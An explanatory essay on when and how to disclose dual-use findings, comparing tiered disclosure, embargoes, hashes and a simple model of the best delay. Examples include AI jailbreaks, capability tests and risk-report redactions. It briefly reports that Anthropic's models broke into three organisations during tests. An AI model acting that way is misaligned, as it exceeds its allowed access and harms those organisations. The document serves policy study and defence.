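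Without a fixed deadline, defenders may also have no reason to hurry, which is the main argument for setting one. In the protein study, the screening companies patched their tools within two weeks although nobody had threatened to publish, but they had agreed to take part and needed only to update their software. Spectre is weak evidence on this point, because the companies involved always had a publication date, even if it kept moving.

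A vague condition for publication, such as a patch being "widely adopted", also lets a vendor say that it hasn't been met to get more time, or that it has to get good publicity. To prevent this, the parties need to agree in advance on a test, a passing score and a tester. For a chatbot safeguard, they might agree that an outside tester will try the reported method and 200 variations on the live service, and that the company passes if no more than two succeed.

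### Adding a latest date

The finder can limit the wait for a working defence by publishing when the defence passes its test or on a latest date, whichever comes first. Suppose engineers expect a repair to take 60 to 120 days, and the finder sets the latest date at day 150. If the repair passes its test on day 110, the finder publishes then. A fixed 90-day deadline would have exposed users for 20 days. If the repair never arrives, the finder publishes on day 150 rather than keeping the result secret indefinitely.

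When a flaw has no known defence and could cause many deaths, publishing everything on the latest date would be reckless. On that date, the finder could instead announce that the flaw exists and how serious it is, and keep the method restricted.

The deadline for publication must also stay fixed in nearly all cases. Google extended the deadline for Spectre and Meltdown twice without destroying the credibility of Project Zero's 90-day limit, probably because the team rarely makes such exceptions and the reason for this one was easy to see. Extensions would be easier to trust if someone with no stake in the product had to approve them and publish the reason after the embargo.

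### Conditions for AI results

When a model finds a flaw in other people's software, publication could wait until the maintainer has released a patch and an agreed share of users, say 90%, have installed it. A browser company can measure this, but the maker of a radio or a hospital device often can't and may not even know who its users are. In those cases, the latest allowed date would usually determine when the result is published. Capable attackers may also use the patch to find the flaw before installation reaches 90%.

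Someone who finds a way past a hosted model's safeguards can wait to publish until an outside tester can no longer make the method work. The tester must try variations as well as the exact text in the report. There is no equivalent point for an open-weight model. The finder could wait for the main hosting companies to add filters, but those would not stop an attacker who runs a private copy.

The condition for publishing the questions in a dangerous-capability test is that the test has been retired and no later test reuses them. This is easy to check, but it protects only the test. If the questions teach something hazardous, they will be just as hazardous after the test is retired.

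The protein study offers a model for publishing safety methods that attackers can also use. The researchers would wait to publish until the updated screen catches an agreed share of evasions in an independent test and the main operators have installed it. Someone would repeat the test as the tools improve. Platforms that screen for illegal sexual imagery could use the same condition if a stronger screen exists.

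No defence exists whose completion would make a capability score safe to publish. Finishing briefings for government agencies or a network operator's emergency exercise does not establish when the public can safely learn the score. A developer that wants time for briefings should set a date for them, because a promise to publish when society is ready could justify withholding the score forever.

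## The case for publishing the finding and restricting the details

Researchers can publish a result and delay only some of its details. When Microsoft's team published its protein-design study, the team disclosed how the screening had failed and how well the patched tools worked, while IBBIS gave only approved users access to the hazardous data. Supporters of tiered disclosure would make this the usual practice. They would publish a conclusion as soon as it was reliable and decide separately how long to withhold each detail that could help an attacker.

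Supporters of this approach point out that different people need different parts of a result. Suppose testers get past a chatbot's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. A hospital considering buying the chatbot needs that figure, and the company that runs it needs the 30 prompts that worked. If the testers keep everything secret until the company has repaired the safeguards, the hospital has to decide without the figure, but if they publish everything, anyone can copy the prompts.

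Publishing a finding while restricting its details works only if readers can use the finding without the details and attackers can't. A test score usually meets both conditions, but a new attack method may not, because a one-sentence description can be enough for a skilled person to reproduce it.

In 2019, AI researchers already felt more strongly about sharing some parts of a result than others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that year of 524 people who had published at two leading conferences, about 17% of those contacted. It found that 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model. It also found that 59% wanted institutions to discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. But the questions about sharing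 concerned research in general, so the answers don't show what the respondents would withhold from a dangerous result.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* applies the idea to tests of whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm. The Forum worries that a report may contain information that helps an attacker, or may draw attention to a route that an attacker had not considered. It therefore recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will create neither hazard.

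The Forum sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. The first is for the public, the second for trusted networks such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other AI developers, and the third for the few parties responsible for dealing with the risk.

| Tier | Information | What to share | Can the result change the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | The question, without hazardous detail | No |
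| 1 | Scientific domain | The general field, and perhaps the subfield | No |
| 1 | Methods in outline | The type of test, with one redacted example question for a benchmark | No |
| 1 | Methods of public benchmarks | Everything | No |
| 1 | Participants | Their expertise in biology and experience with AI | No |
| 1 | Models tested | Names, without singling out especially vulnerable models | Yes |
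| 1 | Example tasks | Harmless examples | Yes |
| 1 | Method of analysis | Enough for readers to assess the figures | Yes |
| 1 | Main findings | Accuracy and general level of risk, with and without safeguards | Yes |
| 1 | Results on public benchmarks | Everything | No |
| 1 | Limitations | Weak statistics, bias and doubts about wider application | No |
| 2 | Full threat models | Who might cause harm and how, with the gravest cases mostly private | Yes |
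| 2 | Methods in depth | New techniques and sensitive datasets | No |
| 2 | Detailed analysis | What the results imply about real-world harm | Yes |
| 2 | Model enhancements | Techniques that made the model perform better | Yes |
| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities | How to exploit a particular model | Yes |
| 3 | Training data | Nothing outside this tier, though a developer may announce what it excluded | No |
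| 3 | Private datasets | Test data, for developers, evaluators and security agencies that need it | No |

The experts whom the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish model enhancements. Many were in favor, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried to get a high one. Others feared that the techniques would help people misuse the model. As a compromise, the Forum suggests telling the public how many hours the testers spent, or that they gave the model tools, and sharing the rest with trusted researchers.

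Eight of the 18 items can change tier once the result is known. An example task that specifies hazardous information moves from the first tier to the second or third. Analysis details that specify capabilities useful for misuse also move to the second tier. If the results point to an exploitable vulnerability, the Forum wants the findings kept from the public until someone has fixed the vulnerability.

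Deciding whether to name the model is harder. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, even at some risk, so that outside security experts can help. But it also advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable vulnerability if doing so could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a public model with such a vulnerability, and the Forum doesn't explain which takes priority.

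A disclosure rule that depends on the result can reveal it. If a developer publishes its method of analysis whenever a model proves harmless, readers will draw conclusions from the first report that leaves it out. The developer could avoid this by deciding on the format before the test and giving the same level of detail whatever the result. But it would then have to withhold harmless information from most reports to protect the few dangerous ones.

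However, the Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, since such a report should contain less that could cause harm and outsiders need to check the claim. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, lists what a reader needs for that check. But following this advice makes openness vary with the result, so a developer can't also keep its format constant.

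The tiers determine who gets information much more than when they get it. The Forum gives only one period, an example of 12 months for a specific vulnerability. It doesn't explain why 12 months is suitable, and it sets no date for moving a full threat model or a detailed analysis from trusted networks to the public. A researcher who adopted the tiers would still have to choose those dates.

### A ladder with a date for review

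In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a four-level disclosure ladder that covers when to release restricted material. At level 0, researchers publish their code, data and overall results. At level 1, they publish the same material with dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details removed, and record why. At level 2, they give sensitive material to vetted outsiders who can repeat the work or try to break it. At level 3, they immediately disclose that restricted material exists and why it is restricted, then release it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

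Level 3 combines quick publication of the finding with an embargo on the details. The public learns on the first day that researchers have withheld something, so the researchers can't forget about it without anyone noticing. The levels can also overlap. For example, a jailbreak prompt could go to vetted testers immediately and to everyone else a year later.

Navaie compares this to drug research. A pharmaceutical company keeps its manufacturing process secret but publishes its trial protocol, its plan for analysing the data and the side effects it found. Readers can then judge the evidence for the drug without being able to make it.

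To restrict anything, the review committee must complete a five-part form: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The public log entry shows the level, the kinds of material withheld and the review date.

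The form makes it harder to restrict a result merely because it is embarrassing. It doesn't guarantee release, since the committee may renew the restriction on the date set for reconsidering it. A level-3 condition such as "after risks reduce" is as open to argument as the vague conditions for a working defence, so a latest date would help here too.

Navaie tested his scoring system for research papers on eight published papers, and two scorers agreed well enough to suggest that people can use it consistently. Their agreement does not show whether a committee would choose good delays. He lets companies replace the outside expert with an internal safety team when the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk still need a named external reviewer.

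### Proving that a withheld text exists

Researchers who withhold a text can publish its hash now and use it later to prove they already had the text, as Anthropic does for software flaws. A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, so anyone who later sees the text can check it against the published one. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to write a second text with the same hash.

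Anthropic's ledger uses SHA-3-512, a hash function that produces 512-bit strings. The ledger lists the date of discovery once the maintainer has the report, and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes.

A hash alone does not hide a short or predictable text. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of the sentence "The model scored 62%". An outsider can hash the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the match almost instantly. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the sentence before hashing it, and revealing both later. This precaution matters more for capability scores than for software flaws, because a report on a flaw contains too much detail to guess.

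Hashes don't prove that a text is true. A dishonest developer could commit to two contradictory reports and, a year later, reveal whichever looked better. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder to hide because withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, with their hashes and dates. Outsiders can count how many commitments never led to a published finding.

Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the company computed or posted the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that the text existed by the day they first saw the hash. To prove an earlier date, a company could send each hash to an independent body on the day it wrote the report.

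Hashes are still an easy way to make waiting more attractive. A researcher who fears that a rival will publish first can post a hash of the finding, withhold the finding itself for 90 days and then show who had it earlier.

### Redaction in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several long reports on the dangers its models might pose, with some passages removed. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives two grounds for redaction: the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives training methods and the organisations the company works with as examples of sensitive details. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) adds that the company doesn't want to tell attackers too much about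 its current protections.

These grounds call for different delays. A company could publish a passage about a weak safeguard once it has replaced that safeguard, while a trade secret may stay valuable for years and has nothing to do with safety. So readers need to know which ground applies to each redaction. In the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* from February 2026, even the title of one appendix is redacted, so readers can't tell from the list what the appendix was about.

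Anthropic redacted one incident completely from its August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had a Claude model review the report, which took 24 minutes. The model ranked the missing incident among the most informative about alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It argued that Anthropic could have included an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published the review and called its criticisms fair.

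Publishing the objection was better than cutting the material silently, because readers now know that something important is missing, though they still can't judge whether the cut was necessary. A model trained by the company is a weak substitute for an outside reviewer, and the review opened with an acknowledgment of this conflict of interest.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The trust did not request a review of the August report, according to Zvi (2026), who writes about AI, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Zvi found the 186-page report moderately reassuring and was surprised by how many mistakes the company had chosen to reveal, but he assumed that Anthropic was "not silently omitting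 the worst of it".

Earlier reports gave readers more information to judge them by. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to the testing organisation METR and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of the February report. METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. It also published both its original and updated reviews and explained the differences. METR (2026) promised to update its review again if later changes to the public text affected its opinion.

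This is close to what tiered disclosure should look like. The public gets the conclusion, a named outsider sees the rest, and readers learn where they are relying on that outsider's word.

### The bird-flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish a finding without its methods failed. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird-flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

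The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Health officials watching for dangerous mutations in wild viruses needed some of those details, so the government planned to give them to people with a legitimate reason to have them. The editor of *Science* wanted a written plan for this before agreeing to a redacted version.

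No workable system for restricting access to the details appeared. Someone would have had to decide who qualified to see them, check applicants in dozens of countries and stop them from passing the details on. The teams had altered viruses that came from patients in Vietnam and Indonesia, so it was hard to defend an arrangement in which American officials might decide whether scientists there could read the results. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the participants, mostly flu researchers, concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more for public health than quickly publishing partial ones.

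In March the advisory board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its recommendation. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about five and six months after the board first advised against full publication.

The board had proposed a permanent split between public and restricted information, and the delay lasted until the experts gave up on that split. This took five or six months, which nobody had chosen as the right length. Publication didn't have to wait for a vaccine or new monitoring system. The delay allowed time for argument, which may have been worthwhile, but it didn't protect anyone from the details once they were published.

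Researchers should set up the restricted channel before announcing it. IBBIS had one ready for the protein-design data, and that study had a much narrower group of defenders to serve.

The US rules for this kind of research have changed several times since. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy covering both dual-use biological research and work that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the office to revise or replace it within 120 days. A laboratory planning such work needs to confirm with its funder which version now applies.

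### Nuclear physics before and during the war

Physicists kept a much larger secret for longer. Early in 1939, soon after German chemists discovered that uranium atoms could split, Leo Szilard realised that the process might release enough neutrons to start a chain reaction. He asked physicists in America and Europe not to publish results that would help Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, working in New York, thought the request excessive but went along with it.

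Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not join the voluntary publication embargo among competing research groups. In March and April 1939, it reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium released neutrons and estimated how many. Within days of the second paper, two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The Americans saw no point in staying silent alone and published their own measurements, so the embargo collapsed within months.

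Physicists kept one measurement secret for longer. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Fermi's group found that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the absorption measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway.

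Withholding one number does not fully explain why Germany failed to build a bomb, because some German scientists suspected the impurities in the graphite and officials also thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. Still, the episode shows why a positive or negative result about what works can be worth withholding even when the general idea is public. Publishing it would save a rival from pursuing the wrong approach.

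American physicists organised a better embargo in 1940, after *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93 and British scientists complained. Gregory Breit set up a committee under the National Research Council, and journal editors sent it sensitive papers. If the committee advised against publishing a paper, the journal held it and recorded the date it had arrived, so its authors didn't lose credit for being first. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their report on element 94, now called plutonium, in January 1941. It appeared in 1946 with a note that they had voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war.

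The journal's receipt date served the same purpose as a hash does now, but the author had to trust the editor with the text. Scientists and editors chose to delay publication until the war ended rather than for a fixed period. By then, the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most important fact, that such a weapon was possible.

The wartime embargo on fission research was so effective that the absence of papers itself revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that well-known American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If AI developers that normally publish detailed capability reports suddenly stopped, their silence would likewise suggest that they had found something worth hiding.

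Breit's committee could work because a few journals controlled publication and most of the scientists wanted the same side to win. Neither is true of AI research, where anyone can post a paper online and several competing companies may have the same result. If AI researchers tried an embargo like the nuclear one, someone would probably publish anyway within months, as Joliot-Curie did. A short embargo on one vulnerability needs far less cooperation.

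### Telling governments first

Tiered disclosure needs somebody to receive the restricted details. For a software flaw, this is usually the maintainer, but a new dangerous capability has no obvious recipient. The researchers who studied adaptive computer worms had to work out for themselves which Canadian government bodies to brief.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that developers and independent researchers send evidence of a dual-use capability to a single coordinator within the US government. The coordinator would identify the important reports and pass them to agencies able to respond. These agencies would be grouped by subject, and each group would have a designated leader. Reporting would be compulsory in some cases and voluntary in others.

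The institute also wants developers to accept reports from outside researchers, plan how to respond to them, and agree on a common vocabulary with government. A coordinator could also report good news, such as a model's ability to help defenders find flaws. The purpose is to give the government and other defenders as much time as possible to prepare.

The proposal covers only American companies and agencies. A capability that threatens the power grid in Ohio would threaten Kenya's just as much, but a US coordinator may be slow to tell foreign governments or prefer not to. Intelligence agencies could also want to use a capability before anyone defends against it. A public end date would reduce both risks, and publishing the conclusion alongside the private report would reduce them further.

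Legislators have already set deadlines for some reports to authorities. The main ones are in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, and two American state laws on the most capable AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix | National cyber-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | September 11, 2026 |
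| SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | New York State | January 1, 2027 |

New York amended its law after the governor signed it, and the EU has been revising several of its digital rules, so anyone who must meet these deadlines should check the current official texts.

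The deadlines apply to reports to authorities, and none requires publication. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. A company could therefore meet its 15-day deadline and publish nothing for a year. The short deadlines also don't show how long a publication embargo should last, because an official who receives a report within 24 hours can start work before a patch is finished.

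Most dual-use results would not trigger a report. The European reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it excludes a flaw that a model has just found and nobody has used. SB 53's critical incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but not a high score on a hacking test or a jailbreak that a researcher tries out and reports. The proposed coordinator would fill part of this gap.

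Governments also have trouble getting answers when no clear duty applies. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, members of Congress asked for more information. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including what period the 141,006 reviewed test runs covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The lawmakers also asked about the disclosure of certain events to government bodies, the people affected and the public.

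### Leaks, unequal access and unchecked claims

Restricted details can leak. Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor was reported within weeks of the model's limited release. The Forum's second tier could include several governments, rival companies, vendors and academic researchers, which is a large group to trust with confidential details.

The best way to limit the harm from leaks is to give each recipient only what they need. A network operator may need to know which kind of system is at risk but not how to carry out the attack, while an independent tester may need the working attack but not the developer's training data. If details leak anyway, those who restricted them should lift the restriction quickly, because it then mainly keeps defenders uninformed. The public will at least already know the conclusion, which it wouldn't under a complete embargo.

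Unequal access is harder to fix. Gatekeepers usually approve recipients they already know, such as large companies, friendly governments and famous universities. Critics of Project Glasswing complained that smaller organisations were left out, and poorer countries had even more reason to make the same complaint about bird flu. Published admission rules, a deadline for answering applications and a right of appeal would make the system fairer but also slower and more expensive, so a small research team could offer them only through an outside organisation such as IBBIS.

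Readers may also be unable to check a published conclusion if the developer restricts the evidence for it. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, makes a related criticism in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It considers Anthropic's risk reports valuable for transparency but still largely dependent on self-reporting.

Outside review answers much of this objection when the reviewer can see everything relevant and publish a disagreement. Such review is still rare. Navaie looked for independent replication, outside audits or external attempts to break the main claim in ten papers on AI safety and alignment, and found none. The sample was small and he coded it alone, but even the upper end of his margin of error for the share of papers with such checks is below 28%.

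SB 53 gives outsiders a little more leverage. Developers may redact the safety documents it requires them to publish, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can then compare what the developer published with what it knew. If the developer also published a hash of the full text on the same day, the investigator can detect any later changes to the withheld passages.

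## Calculating when a longer delay helps

People who would publish at once and people who would wait for a defence often disagree about facts: how soon attackers will find the result themselves, how much defenders can do in secret, and how much faster protection would spread if everyone knew. The small mathematical model below can show how these facts combine to set the best delay. It is an illustration made for this reference. Nobody has tested it, and every rate in it is an assumption.

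### A simple model

Suppose researchers tell some defenders about a result on day 0 and publish it on day T. Until then, attackers can get it only by rediscovering it, which happens at a constant rate r per day, so the chance that they have it by day T is 1 − e^(−rT). Once the result is published, attackers can use it immediately. The share of systems or people still unprotected falls at rate s per day while the result is secret and at rate p per day once it is public. On any day when attackers have the result, the harm is proportional to the unprotected share.

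Say 10,000 computers are unprotected, s is 1% a day and p is 4% a day. If the researchers publish today, the average computer stays exposed for another 25 days (1 ÷ 0.04), which makes 250,000 computer-days. If they wait until tomorrow, 100 more computers will be safe before publication, which saves 100 × 25 = 2,500 computer-days. But if attackers already have the result, waiting gives them an extra day against 10,000 computers, which adds 10,000 computer-days. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that attackers already have the result is below 25% (2,500 ÷ 10,000).

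The same reasoning works for any rates. If u is the unprotected share, the harm still to come after publication is u/p. One more day of secrecy lowers it by s × u/p and adds expected harm of (1 − e^(−rT)) × u. Since u appears on both sides, it cancels, and one more day of delay helps while

1 − e^(−rT) < s/p

In words, keep waiting while the chance that attackers already have the result is smaller than the speed of protection in secret divided by its speed in public. The chance starts at zero and only rises, so when s is positive and below p there is a single best delay:

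T* = −ln(1 − s/p) / r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Differentiating the total expected harm with respect to T gives the same answer. The total is the integral of (1 − e^(−rt)) × e^(−st) from day 0 to day T, plus e^(−sT)/p, and its slope changes from negative to positive at T*.

### Two worked cases

If s/p = 0.25, protection spreads four times as fast in public as in secret, and the best delay is 0.288 / r. If attackers also have a 15% chance of rediscovering the result within a year, r is about 0.000445 per day and the best delay is about 646 days. If they instead have a 50% chance within six weeks, r is about 0.0165 per day and the best delay is about 17 days.

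The best date depends only on r and the ratio s/p, but the harm depends on the actual speeds, which the table sets at s = 1% a day and p = 4% a day. One unit of harm is the amount attackers would do in a day if nobody were protected.

| Publication day | Harm if rediscovery is slow (15% in a year) | Harm if rediscovery is fast (50% in six weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 17 | 21.1 | 23.0 |
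| 90 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| 365 | 4.4 | 60.3 |
| 646 | 4.3 | 62.2 |

The figure of 646 days is much less precise than it looks. After a year of secret repairs, fewer than 3% of the computers are still unprotected, so the other nine months make little difference. When rediscovery is fast, even the best delay reduces harm by only 8%, while the customary 90 days increases it by 41% compared with publishing at once.

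A researcher often won't know which case applies. If both seem equally likely, the rule uses the average of the two chances, which reaches 25% after about 40 days. This is much closer to 17 days than to 646 because the fast case raises the average early.

Knowing the minimum time before attackers find a flaw would help more than guessing the average. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), a collection of invented dilemmas, describes researchers who can't predict when attackers will find a flaw but know it will take them at least nine months. In the model, the chance of rediscovery is then zero for nine months, so delay helps for at least that long if defenders are making any progress.

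### Limiting cases

If nobody works on protection in secret but publication would start the work, s is zero and any chance of rediscovery is too high to justify a delay, so the researchers should publish at once. Supporters of full disclosure describe this situation, in which a vendor ignores private reports. The conclusion depends on counting all future harm. Someone who counted only the next year's harm might favour a year of silence because the damage would come after that year.

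If no protection is possible either way, s and p are both zero and the harm never ends. Over a fixed period, each extra day of delay still lowers the harm, but by less and less, because rediscovery is more likely to have already happened. Even an indefinite delay can't prevent more than 1/r days of attacks, which is about 61 days when rediscovery is fast and about six years when it is slow.

If publishing the details doesn't speed up protection, p is no greater than s, and there is no security reason to publish them. There may still be scientific or political reasons. A warning without details might also speed up protection when the details would not.

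### The five kinds of result

The rule gives very different answers for the five kinds of AI result, mostly because of the assumptions. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Result | Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, counted from the patch | Users install at 2% a day without the details and 3% with them. Attackers have a 50% chance of working out the flaw from the patch in 3 days, or in 30 days if they are less capable | 5 days, or 48 days |
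| Way past a hosted model's safeguards | The company repairs the service for everyone on day 30. Attackers have a 50% chance of rediscovery in six weeks | 30 days |
| Capability score for a public model | Defenders prepare at 0.5% a day after private briefings and 2% after publication. Attackers have a 50% chance of learning of the capability in a week | 3 days |
| Questions from a dangerous-capability test | Nothing can protect the test once the questions are out | Until the test is retired |
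| Way to evade a screen for illegal images | A stronger screen exists. Platforms adopt it at 2% a day in secret and 2.5% in public. Attackers have a 50% chance of rediscovery in six weeks | 98 days |

The row for software flaws starts at the patch because it makes little sense to treat the rates as constant before then. While the maintainer is still writing the patch, s is zero, and the rule would favor publishing at once even if the patch were due tomorrow. The row also assumes that attackers didn't have the flaw before the patch came out. Its two answers resemble the differing policies of Project Zero, which no longer waits after a patch, and Anthropic, which plans to wait about 30 days. Either policy could be right, depending on the attackers.

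A hosted model needs a different calculation because the repair protects everyone on the same day. If publication waits for a repair on day 30, and there is a 50% chance of rediscovery within six weeks, attackers would have the method for an average of 6.3 days before the repair. Publishing at once would give them the method for the whole time until the repair, so it would be better only if public pressure brought the repair forward to about day 6. This calculation also suits a maintainer who is still writing a patch, but not the developer of an open-weight model.

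The delay for a capability score is short because we assume anyone can try the model. If only the developer can use it, attackers can't act on the score, and publishing it early does little harm. A delay makes more sense when the score would lead attackers to a public model whose abilities they would otherwise have missed, and when the defenders who most need to prepare are few enough to brief before publication.

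Test questions fit the case in which no protection is possible, with the harm falling on the test.

For the image screen, the best delay depends on how many platforms the researchers can reach privately. If most are small and unknown to them, so that private adoption falls from 2% to 0.5% a day, the best delay drops from 98 days to 14.

### What the model omits

The model treats s, the daily rate of private protection, as fixed, but a publication deadline can raise it. If rediscovery is fast and a promise to publish doubles s from 1% to 2% a day, the best delay grows from 17 to 42 days and the harm falls from 23.0 to 17.7 units. This reduction is more than twice as large as the one from moving publication from day 0 to day 17 with s at 1%.

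*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, centers on how a vendor responds to a disclosure deadline. In the model, a planner acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period before disclosure, and its length affects how quickly the vendor develops a patch and how good the patch is. The best deadline gives the vendor enough time to patch but not so much that it loses the incentive to hurry. Real vendors may respond to deadlines in this way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and vulnerability research, found that the Zero Day Initiative's median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days each year, just inside its 120-day limit.

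The protection rates also change over time. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) found that when a flaw was disclosed before a patch existed, developers were more likely to write the patch soon after disclosure than later. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations that have limited repair capacity and get worse at sorting reports as the backlog grows. If maintainers receive more reports from AI models than they can handle, s may fall while r is rising, and both changes shorten the best delay.

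Attackers also differ in skill. Shevlane and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it. Suppose a share g of the possible harm comes from attackers who can rediscover the result, and the rest from people who need to read it. Delay then helps while g × (1 − e^(−rT)) is below s/p. If g is one half, the best delay in the fast case grows from 17 days to 42. If g is below 25%, more delay always helps, however quickly the skilled attackers rediscover the result, as long as they don't share it.

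The assumption that attackers use a published result immediately is too pessimistic for most software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports detected exploitation within 90 days of publication for 0.6% of Chinese firms' flaws, and about twice that share for large firms elsewhere. Attackers are probably more likely to use flaws they found themselves, since they presumably went looking for a flaw to use. This is a reason to publish sooner than the rule suggests. If they were equally unlikely to use both kinds of flaw, the best delay wouldn't change.

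Publication can't be undone, and some of the harm it causes may be permanent. If publishing causes the same one-off loss whenever it happens, that loss doesn't change the best date, but it can be a reason never to publish. When rediscovery is slow, permanent secrecy leads to almost exactly the same harm as publication on day 646, so even a tiny permanent loss from publishing would justify secrecy. When rediscovery is fast, the loss would have to exceed the harm from about 39 days of attacks on a completely unprotected population. The loss from a pandemic might easily be that large, but the loss from a web browser flaw probably would not.

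Scientific value favors a shorter delay. Other researchers can't check or build on a secret result, and that harm doesn't shrink as computers become protected. If each day of secrecy harms science 1% as much as a day of attacks harms an unprotected population, the best delay in the slow case falls from 646 days to about 263. Results with great scientific value and few remaining targets should come out long before rediscovery becomes likely.

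### Other models of timing

Canann's model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* includes a hacker who decides whether searching for unknown flaws is worth the effort, and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy. Easier searching also favours earlier publication in the simple model above, because it raises r. When searching is hard, the models differ: Canann's hacker may never look, so silence can work indefinitely, while attackers in the simple model find flaws at a constant rate and so always find the flaw eventually.

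Recent models deal with the release of AI systems that can find flaws. This decision differs from publishing a single result, but the timing is similar. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that can give defenders a new AI model some weeks before attackers get it. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the patch.

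For a release like that of Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start is 24 weeks when the two sides compete over two flaws and 12 weeks when they compete over one. Both numbers are based on estimates, not measurements. Five simulated experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1, estimated how often each side would succeed. The researchers also chose a penalty for delay from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum.

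In the simple model, doubling r, s and p together would halve both the best delay and the total harm. Landolt and colleagues compare giving better AI to both sides with giving it to defenders alone. They find that giving both sides a stronger model barely helps defenders, because users still install patches at the old speed. If AI speeds up discovery more than installation, shorter deadlines alone won't make users safer.

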